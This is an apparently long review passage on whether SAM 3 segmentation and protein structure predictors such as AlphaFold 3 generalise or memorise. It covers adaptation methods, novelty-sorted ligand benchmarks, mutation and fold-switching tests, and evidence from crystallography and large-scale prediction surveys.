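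Deliberate perturbation is a different kind of test because an attacker chooses the changes to cause the largest possible error, so resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to attacks. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of degraded satellite images, cites work by Qiao and colleagues that tested the original SAM against such attacks, ordinary noise and partly hidden objects. Neither *ActiveSAM* nor *ROSE-SAM3* repeats the attacks on SAM 3.

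### Finding the source of the errors

A low mean IoU can result from inaccurate outlines or from wrong labels on accurate outlines. To distinguish these causes, Zhu and colleagues replaced one part of SAM 3's output at a time with the correct answers.

The key experiment kept every region that SAM 3 had drawn but relabeled it with the true category that covered most of its pixels. Mean IoU on ADE20K rose by 47.2 points, from 37.5 to about 85. The reverse experiment replaced SAM 3's regions with perfect ones and used SAM 3's own scores to assign their categories. Many errors remained on all three datasets, and the ADE20K score fell below that of the unmodified model.

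An example shows why the gain from correcting names suggests that SAM 3's errors were mainly in recognition. Suppose a cushion covers 1,000 pixels, and the model marks 950 of them plus 50 pixels of the sofa. The region's IoU is 950/1,050, or 0.90. If the model calls the region "pillow", the IoU for "cushion" in that image is 0, and it would be 0 even if the outline were perfect. Correcting the name raises the IoU to 0.90 without changing the outline. If poor outlines had caused most of SAM 3's errors, correcting the names could not have raised the score so much.

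The pattern of errors supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues counted SAM 3 as failing on an object if it gave the right category to fewer than half of the object's pixels. It failed on 40% of objects in ADE20K, 41% in Cityscapes and 57% in iSAID. In those objects, it mislabelled 94% to 98% of the pixels on average. Poor outlining would have left errors near the edges, but these errors typically covered nearly all of the object.

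The figure of 47.2 points overstates what better recognition could achieve in practice, because the correction also removed false alarms by relabelling any region that lay mostly on background as background. The test with perfect regions was not an exact counterpart, since the researchers had to change how the model named regions as well as where the regions were. The change in naming may be why the score fell.

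Some of the errors may also come from the dataset. ADE20K treats "cushion" and "pillow" as separate categories, but people do not distinguish them consistently, so a model can lose points for applying the words differently than the dataset does. On 12 images with cushions, SAM 3 had an IoU of 7.5% with the prompt "cushion" and 49.1% with "pillow".

SAM 3's outlines were also imperfect. For the objects it recognised, the median IoU was 78% on ADE20K and 70% on the aerial images. Its outlines might be worse for the objects it failed to recognise, since those may be the blurred or hidden ones.

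Recognising an object and outlining it are also harder to separate when the concept depends on context, as with a moth camouflaged on bark. When Wu and colleagues prompted SAM 3 with "camouflaged object", its map before filtering had an IoU of 0.473. The IoU rose to 0.767 with "camouflaged animal" and 0.797 with the animal's name. A better description improved which pixels the model marked, as well as which results it kept after filtering.

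### Adapting the model to a new field

If recognition is the main weakness, a modest amount of extra training should fix much of it. Zhu and colleagues built their method, TAG, on this idea. They left SAM 3 unchanged and trained small additional components with 3.1 million parameters. For labels, they used only lists of the categories in each training image, with no hand-drawn masks. People supplied the lists in one version, and a language model did in another.

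| Mean IoU | SAM 3, unmodified | TAG, lists from a language model | TAG, lists from people | Best model trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (ADE20K) | 37.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| City streets (Cityscapes) | 66.9 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| Aerial photographs (iSAID) | 27.6 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The gain on aerial photographs implies that the model could already outline objects such as ships and harbours, because a list saying that an image contains them gives no information about their shapes. On VOC, a benchmark of ordinary photographs, SAM 3 started at 83.5 and gained only six points, so adaptation helped most where the images were least familiar.

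Adapters, small trainable parts added to a model, have also closed the gap on context-dependent concepts. Wu and colleagues trained an adapter called UNVEIL, about 3% the size of SAM 3, in 17 hours on eight graphics cards. It raised the overall score on seven tasks, including shadows, mirrors, camouflage and edges, from 46.5 to 90.5 out of 100. UNVEIL ranked first or tied for first against specialised models on six of the seven. *ViCo-SAM3* (2026) reports the best results on a camouflage benchmark whose 61 test categories were absent from its extra training, which suggests that an adapter can learn something general about camouflage.

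In medicine, Jiang and colleagues retrained all of SAM 3 on about 65,400 images from 33 public datasets. The average Dice score rose from 54.0% to 77.0% on the ten related datasets, and from 11.9% to 73.9% on the seven kept out of training. On the two polyp collections, it rose from zero to 87.9% and 86.1%. The training data included all four types of image in the seven held-out datasets, so the result shows that the adaptation carries over to new collections, but not that it carries over to new kinds of scan. Jiang and colleagues compared the retrained model only with the original SAM 3, so their results do not show whether a hospital would do better with a specialised model.

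Earlier results for the 2023 model are encouraging, but the test favoured it. *Don't waste SAM* (Abou Baker and Handmann, 2023) retrained SAM's mask decoder on three datasets of rubbish. Its mean IoU rose from 61.1 to 82.8 on a recycling conveyor belt, from 46.3 to 61.1 on litter outdoors, and from 66.4 to 78.9 on rubbish under water. DeepLabv3+, a conventional model, scored 52.1, 29.2 and 80.3. SAM received a box from the reference mask for every object, while DeepLabv3+ had to find the objects itself. SAM's lead on the first two datasets is therefore not sound evidence for fine-tuning, but its own gains are, since it had the boxes both before and after retraining.

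In *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3*, Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026) pasted a example image and a new image side by side, drew a box around the object in the example, and had an unmodified SAM 3 find the matching object in the other half. When also given the category's name, SAM 3 scored 81.2 on a benchmark of 20 common categories, about the same as the best method trained for this task, which scored 81.0. With five examples, SAM 3 hardly improved, and the trained method led by four points. Adding boxes to mark what the model should ignore made the results worse.

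The benchmark is meant to test new categories, but SAM 3's training data almost certainly included things like buses and cats, so the technique might do less well on a rare defect. SAM 2's results on camouflage give some reason to suspect this. When Zhao and colleagues gave it 20 labelled examples, it scored 0.680 on COD10K, while Spider, a model trained on such tasks, scored 0.867.

Adaptation can also damage the model's existing abilities. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned SAM 3 directly on their seven tasks, and its score on Meta's SA-Co/Gold benchmark fell from 53.9 to 48.7. A lighter form of fine-tuning lowered the score more, to 45.8. UNVEIL avoids this by running alongside the original model, and TAG also leaves the original weights unchanged. But Zhu and colleagues found that corrections learned on one dataset gave uneven and occasionally negative results on new categories, and they recommend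 adapting to each target field separately.

### Whether this amounts to segmenting anything

If "anything" means every object in every kind of image, without further training, these tests refute the claim, since one model scored zero on colon polyps when given a text prompt. The tests also count against Meta AI's prediction that practitioners would "by and large" no longer need to fine-tune, at least for specialised images when no one supplies a box.

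The name "Segment Anything" is much easier to defend if it refers to the original task, which was to segment whatever a user points at. When given a box, the 2023 and 2024 models matched or beat specialists on most of the lesions, camouflaged animals and glass objects that Zhao and colleagues tried. Shadows and battery plates were exceptions, but there were fewer exceptions than the failures with text prompts suggest. This defense is harder to make for SAM 3, because Meta widened the task in 2025 to include finding objects as well as outlining them.

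The results more strongly support the claim that Segment Anything lets researchers solve segmentation in many fields with little manual work. Previously, a team that wanted to map ships in aerial photographs needed people to trace thousands of ships. With TAG, the team needs a list of what each photograph contains, and a language model can write a usable one. In AlQuraishi's terms, segmentation in a new field has become more like engineering, because researchers know what to do and roughly how much work it will take.

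Public datasets made the medical retraining possible, but a laboratory that studies a rare disease or uses a new type of microscope may have nothing comparable. Even a team that needs no labels for training must have some labeled images to test the model, because SAM 3 can fail without any visible sign. If it returns no mask for a colonoscopy image, there may be no polyp, or the model may have missed one. The team can measure how often each happens only by using images that an expert has already checked.

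## Controlled tests of memorisation and physics in structure predictors

Medical scans and aerial photographs look very different from everyday photographs, so a low SAM 3 score on them clearly points to trouble with unfamiliar material. Unfamiliar molecules are harder to identify, because two proteins with very different sequences can bind a drug in the same way. A structure predictor can therefore do well on newly published structures by reproducing old ones.

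An average score can hide poor performance on complexes unlike those in the training data. On PoseBusters, a common benchmark of proteins with bound ligands, AlphaFold 3 places 80.5% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true position, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that 87% of the benchmark's complexes score above 50 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the training data. A program that got 90% of those complexes right and only 10% of the others would score 79.6%, almost the same as a program that got 80% of both groups right. Only the second program would be much use to a chemist working on a new kind of drug.

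Testing whether a score reflects general rules or recall, which is a question of construct validity, requires an experiment in which the two lead to different results. Researchers have sorted test cases by their similarity to the training data, altered inputs so that the physically correct answer changes, chosen proteins with two known shapes, and removed the databases that a predictor uses. In these studies, "memorisation" usually means that a prediction follows a similar training example even where the new case should differ, and seldom means a stored copy.

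### Sorting complexes by novelty

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein-ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021. That date marks the end of the training data for AlphaFold 3 and for Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, three co-folding models of similar design. For each complex they searched the training data for the closest match, using the score

similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap.

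Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common, and ligand overlap measures how much the two bound molecules coincide in shape and chemical features. If a new complex shares 90% of its pocket with an old one but the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 out of 100. So a complex counts as fairly novel if its pocket is similar to a known one but its ligand sits in a new position.

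A prediction counted as successful if the ligand lay within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were accurate. All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell, including AlphaFold 3, which did slightly better than the others.

Novel complexes might simply be harder, so the decline alone does not prove memorisation. To check this, the researchers gave a conventional docking program the exact protein shape from each experiment and the location of the pocket. Its success rate was much the same for novel and familiar complexes, so the novel ones were not harder in physical terms. The researchers also had software copy the ligand's pose from the closest training complex into a model of the new protein and make small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this did almost as well as AlphaFold 3, at least when judged only by the 2 Å limit.

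These comparisons do not show that docking is the better tool, because they used the protein's exact ligand-bound shape, which a researcher with a new protein does not have. They also assumed a perfect way of choosing among 25 candidate poses. Docking ligands into AlphaFold 3's own protein models is closer to real use, and success there again depended on similarity to the training data.

AlphaFold 3 usually found the right pocket and predicted the surrounding protein broadly correctly, so most failures were in how it placed the ligand within the pocket. Choosing better among the 25 candidates it generated for each complex would help only a little, because even the candidate closest to the experimental structure became less accurate as novelty increased.

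More data of the same kind may not be enough. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. More of the test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but at any given level of similarity, Boltz-2 did not do noticeably better than Boltz-1. All the models did better on molecules that appear in the PDB in many different proteins, such as nucleotides and their relatives. Variety may therefore matter more than volume, so the value of OpenBind's planned 500,000 structures may depend on how varied they are.

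Relying on precedent makes sense in much of drug discovery, where chemists often make a series of similar molecules for one known protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) tested such a case using part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 each placed more than half of 489 ligands within 2 Å of their newly determined positions, and did better than a standard docking program. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found that co-folding models generally beat docking, though new binding poses remained difficult for them.

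But a similar training example can mislead a model. In one of Škrinjar and colleagues' examples, all four models predicted part of a drug as its mirror image, even though the input specified the correct form. The models may have copied a similar group in the closest training complex.

### A much better score on the novel cases

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, which succeeded on 50% of the hardest complexes in Runs N' Poses, those with a similarity of 20 or less. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 23.3%. The version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page has only 76 of these complexes, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere in the ranges of roughly 39–61% for IsoDDE and 14–33% for AlphaFold 3. These ranges don't overlap, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

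One of the company's examples is a small molecule that binds between two copies of an immune receptor, in a pocket that forms only when the molecule binds. IsoDDE predicted the complex correctly, and AlphaFold 3 did not. The company also reported that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 on 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, the category in which CASP's entrants had struggled most.

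Mohammed AlQuraishi, who treated most of these problems as engineering in his 2020 forecast, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He added that outsiders know nothing about the details. The company's 27-page report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, gives little information about how the system works.

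Isomorphic's secrecy makes it harder to test for memorisation, because researchers can sort test cases by novelty only if they know the training data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside can tell how much such data contributed. A complex with no precedent in the public archive might have one in a private collection. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was making gains with public data.

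If Corso is right, the steep decline in AlphaFold 3's results comes from how its developers built and trained it, and better methods can reduce it. If IsoDDE's result came from private data, it shows that broader training data helps, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned general rules. Either way, it is no longer safe to assume that learned models must fail on unfamiliar complexes. However, IsoDDE still failed on half of the hardest group, and the comparison came from its developer.

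### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Another kind of test changes the input so that the physically plausible structure differs from known structures of similar molecules. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, began with the human enzyme CDK2 and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in the enzyme's binding pocket hold it in place.

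The researchers identified 11 residues that touch ATP and replaced all of them in three versions of the sequence. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the pocket lost most of its ability to hold ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a co-folding version of RoseTTAFold.

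With glycine, all four models still placed ATP in the pocket in the same general pose. With phenylalanine, some models moved ATP, but the predictions were still biased towards the original site, and several contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Memorisation could explain this, since the complex of CDK2 with ATP was in the training data. But three of the four models behaved the same way with a second enzyme, MEK1, and an inhibitor that were not in the training data.

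To test whether ATP should still bind, Masters and colleagues simulated the normal and altered complexes in atomic detail. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal enzyme, 42% with glycine, and never with phenylalanine or the dissimilar residues. The glycine version is weak evidence against the models because ATP often stayed bound in the simulations. The other two versions are much stronger evidence.

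The researchers then applied all three changes to 285 complexes and predicted their structures with AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position before the changes, and 42–52% did afterwards. This drop of between a third and almost a half shows that the residues in the pocket affected the predictions. The share should have fallen much further, though simulations of the individual complexes would be needed to determine how far.

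Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, and each methyl group added to it removes one bond. As methyl groups were added, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the molecule out of the pocket, Boltz-1 hardly moved it, and Chai-1 ejected it after the first. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as the expected one. But in their simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 seems to have ejected it too early.

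These errors probably come from the alignments and templates that most of these models use. Even after 11 residues are changed in a protein of several hundred, the search for relatives finds the same proteins, and those have working pockets.

One defence of AlphaFold 3 is that its developers trained it to reproduce structures in the PDB, and no natural protein has its ATP pocket packed with phenylalanine. The PDB records complexes that formed, with few examples of molecules failing to bind, so asking the model for a complex in effect assumes that one exists. The model can therefore be good at predicting where a molecule binds but poor at predicting whether it binds. Masters and colleagues accept that the predictions are often useful starting points, but recommend checking them with physical simulations before relying on them. The defence is weaker for protein engineering, because engineers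 alter binding sites on purpose and need to know what the change will do.

### Real mutations

Tests on whole proteins show the same insensitivity. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3's predictions for 200 proteins stayed the same when the researchers mutated up to 40% of the residues, including with substitutions meant to destabilise the protein. Natural relatives often differ by that much and still share a fold, so the unchanged predictions are a more serious problem for the destabilising substitutions. ESMFold, which does not use an alignment of related sequences, was more sensitive to the mutations, but this is an advantage only if the changes it predicts are correct.

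Experiments on real mutants can check that. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) collected 6,967 pairs of proteins that differ by a single amino acid and both have crystal structures. They used only proteins whose normal form had at least five crystal structures, because repeat structures of an unchanged protein differ slightly.

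For each residue they measured how much the distances to its neighbours changed between two structures, and then calculated

relative deformation = (average change from normal to mutant) / (average change between repeats of the normal form).

For example, if the distances typically differ by 0.2 Å between repeats and by 0.6 Å between the normal form and the mutant, the relative deformation is 3. It averaged about 2 at the site of the mutation and only slightly above 1 more than 12–15 Å away. Most single mutations therefore change the structure only a little, and mainly near the mutated site.

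Liu and colleagues then calculated the same ratio from AlphaFold 3's predictions of the mutants. The correlation between predicted and measured values was about 0.55 across all the pairs, but only about 0.2 for the mutations with the largest effects, more than five standard deviations above the normal variation. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for about 30% of the variation across all the pairs and about 4% among the largest effects. High-confidence predictions were no better, and Boltz-2 gave similar results.

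AlphaFold 3 would have looked much better without the comparison to repeat structures. Its predictions correlated with the raw changes at about 0.75, but the ordinary variation between repeats predicted those changes about as well. Flexible parts of a protein differ more between any two structures, mutant or not, so a program can score well on raw changes just by recognising which parts are flexible.

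Looking only at the largest effects could explain part of the drop, since correlations often shrink when researchers keep only extreme cases. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because Liu and colleagues found that another measure, the change in the protein's exposure to water after each mutation, correlated with the deformation at about 0.6 both overall and for the largest effects. This measure cannot replace AlphaFold 3, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure.

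Laboratories made and crystallised every one of these mutants, so one cannot dismiss them as unnatural inputs. Liu and colleagues propose instead that AlphaFold 3 learned to reproduce one structure per sequence and not the difference between two structures. The PDB has relatively few matched pairs from which to learn such differences. For most mutations, a prediction close to the normal structure is also correct. Such a prediction is wrong for the minority that change the structure most, which are often the ones a researcher wants to understand.

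### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins can refold completely. For example, one end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a pair of helices until the protein binds to its partners, then becomes a sheet. Such fold-switching proteins make up perhaps 4–5% of all proteins (Lee and Porter, 2026, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*). They suit tests of memorisation because one sequence has two correct structures, and researchers can check which of them was in the training data.

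Lee and Porter review a study that used several versions of AlphaFold to generate about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switching proteins. The programs found the less common fold for 35% of the proteins when both folds were in the training data. When the second fold was not, they succeeded for one of seven proteins. Seven proteins are too few to establish a lower success rate, since one success in seven is compatible with a true rate between 0.4% and 58%.

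Other evidence in the review is more persuasive. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicted the second fold from a single sequence, without related sequences to compare, so it had little to use except what it had learned in training. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 also predict that pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune signalling protein, has the same structure as the finished protein, although experiments show that the two differ substantially. The training data included the finished protein's structure but nothing resembling the precursor's.

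Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 does better than this. A full alignment mixes relatives that favour one fold with relatives that favour the other, so they sorted the sequences into clusters and gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time. For RfaH and another fold-switching protein, Mad2, 12 of 345 clusters gave a structure consistent with experiment at least half the time. When they shuffled the columns of those alignments, which should destroy the evidence of paired mutations, AlphaFold 2 succeeded less often. They concluded that it was predicting the second fold from the paired mutations.

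Lee and Porter reply that this "misses the point". Their question is whether AlphaFold 2 could have predicted the second fold if that fold had not been in its training data. They tested this with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé had retrained on structures that excluded the alternative shapes. Lee and Porter gave CFold the same 12 clusters and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched either experimental form. CFold did predict one form of each protein from the full alignments, so it could use paired mutations when they were plentiful.

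The two experiments are compatible. Shuffling shows that the content of the alignment matters, but retraining shows that the content of those small clusters was not enough, at least for CFold. A cluster might act as a cue that leads AlphaFold 2 to a fold from its training data, and Lee and Porter describe a method, CF-random, that deliberately exploits such associations. However, CFold differs from AlphaFold 2 by more than one missing memory, because retraining also changes everything else the network learned.

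CFold also provides some of the best evidence against pure memorisation. It correctly predicted 57% of the alternative shapes that Bryant and Noé kept out of its training. These shapes involved small or moderate changes, such as two domains swinging relative to each other, that leave most contacts between residues the same. AlphaFold's design can therefore generalise to new shapes, but apparently not to a different set of contacts.

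### Open and closed enzymes

Less drastic changes can also reveal the influence of the training data. Many enzymes close around the molecule they act on. In *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand-induced domain motion in enzymes*, Yu, Bekar-Cesaretli and colleagues (2026) used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of 82 such enzymes with and without that molecule. Without the molecule, the enzyme should usually be open.

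For enzymes with more unbound than bound structures in the PDB, 64.8% of the predictions without the molecule were closer to the open form. For enzymes with more bound structures, 75.5% were closed, even without the molecule. Adding the molecule had only a moderate effect in either group. It had a substantial effect on enzymes with few structures in the training data, which suggests that AlphaFold 3 can respond to a ligand when the training data provides no strong precedent. But molecules that do not bind to the enzyme caused much the same motion, though with lower confidence, so the response is not very specific.

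Results are more favourable for kinases, a family of enzymes. *VsNsBench* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 had a 75% success rate in predicting the shape that each inhibitor induces, and concludes that the model does adjust its predicted protein structures to the ligand. Kinases are among the most heavily studied drug targets, so the result may apply more to well-studied proteins than to proteins in general.

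People who use AlphaFold to predict a single, stable structure can reasonably regard all this as outside its purpose. But when a protein has two real shapes, the output does not show which one AlphaFold predicted, or that a second exists.

### Drawing other shapes out of AlphaFold 3

In 2026 several groups tried to obtain the missing shapes without retraining the model. AZoLifeSciences' *Repulsive Bias Forces AlphaFold3 to Uncover Alternative Dynamic Protein States* (2026) describes AF3-ReD, a method developed by Jun Ohnuki and Kei-ichi Okazaki in Japan. Each time AlphaFold 3 removes some noise, it moves the atoms toward an arrangement that is more probable under the model, so repeated runs tend to produce the same shape. AF3-ReD runs the prediction repeatedly and adds a penalty that grows as the atoms approach any earlier result, which pushes each new prediction away from those results.

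The example is part of the enzyme that makes ATP. It closes when ATP binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the open form even with ATP present. AF3-ReD produced the open form, the closed form and shapes in between.

In *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz‑2 via Pair Representation Scaling*, Suzuki and Amagasa (2026) used a simpler method, multiplying AlphaFold 3's internal table of residue pairs by a single number before the main network processed it. On 86 proteins with two known states, this recovered states that the standard procedure misses, including some for proteins that entered the PDB after the training data ended. In *Several multiple sequence alignment-perturbing methods enhance AlphaFold3 sampling of alternative protein states*, Eriksson Lidbrink, Nissen and colleagues (2026) changed the alignment instead. On 107 proteins, they found that techniques developed for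 AlphaFold 2, such as hiding some of the columns or using only some of the sequences, also help AlphaFold 3 sample alternative states.

These results weaken the view that AlphaFold 3 has learned only one shape per protein. The standard procedure evidently fails to retrieve much of the information in the network. The results do not establish where that information came from, because a protein that was added to the PDB late can have an older relative in the same state. The partial successes in predicting changing shapes in CASP16 likewise all had partial templates.

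A wider range of predicted shapes also creates a problem of selection. When both of a protein's states are known, researchers can find them among the predictions, but with a new protein they would have to decide which shapes are real and how much time the protein spends in each. A penalty for repeating earlier results encourages varied predictions even if the protein does not change shape.

### Taking the databases away

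A predictor can also look up precedents. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much this contributes, using general-purpose coding agents instead of a specialised model. Twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to predict the structures of CASP16 targets within a fixed time. They could write and run programs but could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. They could search databases of sequences and structures in only one of the two conditions.

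The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases, which suggests roughly the right topology, and 24.1 without them, which is close to the score of a random model. With the databases, the agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template. On targets for which the search found no template, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

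The experiment also gives a useful baseline for AlphaFold 3. A high score on a target with a close template is weak evidence of what a predictor has learned, because an agent that finds and adapts an old structure can score nearly as well. On the other targets, AlphaFold 3 scores far higher than the agent, which shows that it does considerably more than look up a similar structure. Part of that advantage may come from folds it saw in training, which a search by sequence would not find. But the advantage also fits Škrinjar and colleagues' view that AlphaFold 2 generalised to proteins without known relatives in the PDB by learning from paired mutations across billions of sequences. No comparable record exists for ligands, which may be why the same approach works less well for them.

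The agents lost access to sequences and structures at the same time, so the drop from 56.9 to 24.1 does not show which of the two they needed more. Removing both is also a harsh test, since biologists always have the databases and AlphaFold itself loses accuracy when it has few related sequences to compare. An agent that can find the right template and build a sound model from it is doing what expert modellers did for decades.

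Physics-based scoring did not make up for the missing precedents. The agents could score their attempts with Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, and with a traditional force field (a set of equations for a molecule's energy). When an agent made two attempts at the same protein, these scores identified the better one barely more often than chance.

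## Evidence from use and from the later course of both fields

People still run laboratory experiments and draw outlines by hand, though often with help from AlphaFold and Segment Anything, which seemed likely to end this work. People's use of these systems is weaker evidence of accuracy than a controlled test, because a rough answer can save a lot of work for someone who is going to check it anyway. Continued experiments don't prove that the predictions failed either, since researchers who know a protein's fold may want to know something else about it.

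### Predictions against crystallographic data

To decide whether it still needs an experiment, a laboratory has to know how often a confident prediction is wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with electron density maps of 102 crystals. They calculated the maps from X-ray data in the PDB without using the deposited structures, because any errors in those structures would have counted against the predictions. The calculation started from AlphaFold's own predictions, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

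The deposited structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions (1 is a perfect fit). This counts against the suggestion, made after CASP14, that AlphaFold's models might be closer to the truth than the deposited structures.

Terwilliger and colleagues measured how much two good experiments disagree by comparing 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same molecule packed differently in its crystal. The median difference in the backbone was 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between a prediction and the deposited structure. Much of the gap came from gradual distortion along the chain or from domains in slightly wrong positions. When software smoothly bent the models to remove such differences, both medians fell to 0.4 Å. A typical predicted backbone therefore matched the deposited structure about as closely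 as a second experiment did over short distances, but less closely in its overall arrangement.

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, was a useful guide to the errors but did not catch all of them.

| pLDDT of the residue | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures, for comparison | 0.3 Å | 5% |

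Some of these residues may have been correct relative to their neighbours but displaced by an error elsewhere in the chain. Because pLDDT predicts only how accurate a residue's position is relative to its neighbours, the 10% figure probably overstates how often the score was wrong. The error still matters to a researcher who needs the overall shape.

The side-chain test removes this complication. Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone and checked it against the map. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly conflicted with the data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. The predictions were no better for functionally important residues. Of the 733 residues discussed individually in publications about these proteins, 7% had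 predicted side chains that conflicted with the data.

The sample favoured AlphaFold because it predicted 86% of the residues with very high confidence, whereas only 36% of residues in human proteins reach that level, partly because many human proteins have regions without a fixed shape. Other features of the comparison put AlphaFold at a disadvantage. Terwilliger and colleagues chose structures that had probably been relatively hard to determine, while the pairs of crystal structures all had high resolution. AlphaFold 2 also had no information about bound molecules or partner proteins. For example, it predicted a compact chain for a protein that actually swaps parts with a second copy of itself. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

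### A starting point for experiments

Errors of this size matter less when a prediction only has to serve as a starting point for an experiment. In molecular replacement, which Lupas and colleagues used to test AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, crystallographers need a model similar to their protein to turn X-ray data into a structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold's predictions worked after every model from the PDB had failed. Software now automates much of the process. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents a tool that alternates between predicting a structure and rebuilding it to fit the X-ray data.

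*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) measured how far this practice has spread, using 61,638 protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Before July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions, laboratories used molecular replacement for just under half of the crystal structures with no detectable relative in the PDB. That share then rose by 21 percentage points. For proteins with close relatives, where the method was already standard, the share rose by only five to seven points.

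The starting models that crystallographers reported suggest that AlphaFold was the cause. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular replacement structures without a close relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a close relative. This is strong evidence that the predictions are useful where researchers previously had little to work with, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because crystallographers then correct the model against their data.

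Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited experimental structures at the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before, or perhaps slightly faster. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also continued to publish experimental structures at a similar rate.

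If laboratories were leaving the easy proteins to AlphaFold, the proteins they chose to study should have become harder for it to predict. AlphaFold's average confidence score for those proteins dropped by only one point out of 100. However, Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Qian that found researchers did move away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. AlphaFold may therefore be replacing some laboratory work, but too little to change the overall average much.

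Experiments can answer questions that a standard AlphaFold prediction does not. For example, researchers can determine a protein's shape with a particular drug attached or at a particular acidity, which may be worth doing even if AlphaFold has predicted the protein's usual shape perfectly. Structural biologists do have an interest in continuing the work they trained for, and Hill and Stein acknowledge that some new structures may add little.

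### Surveys too large for a laboratory

AlphaFold has also made it possible to study more proteins than any laboratory could handle. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how about 1.7 million pairs of proteins from the same virus might fit together. The survey covered 2,812 viruses from families that infect humans and produced 8,028 high-confidence structures. Hill and Stein estimate that determining one structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, so determining all of these by experiment could cost over $800 million.

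Only about 0.5% of the pairs gave a high-confidence structure, but most pairs of proteins in a virus probably do not bind to each other, so this figure is not a success rate. Han and colleagues grouped similar contact surfaces into 1,598 clusters, of which 471 resembled nothing in the PDB. These 471 may be the most valuable results, but they are also the least certain, because there is no known structure to compare them with and some of AlphaFold's worst errors in CASP were on viral proteins. The predictions correctly identified where certain viral enzymes cut other proteins, which supports the method for those enzymes.

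In May 2026 Biohub, a biomedical institute in the United States, released a still larger collection, the ESM Atlas. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that it contains 1.1 billion structures predicted by the model ESMFold2. AlphaFold's database has just over 200 million. Most of the additional proteins come from poorly studied DNA found in soil, seawater and other environments.

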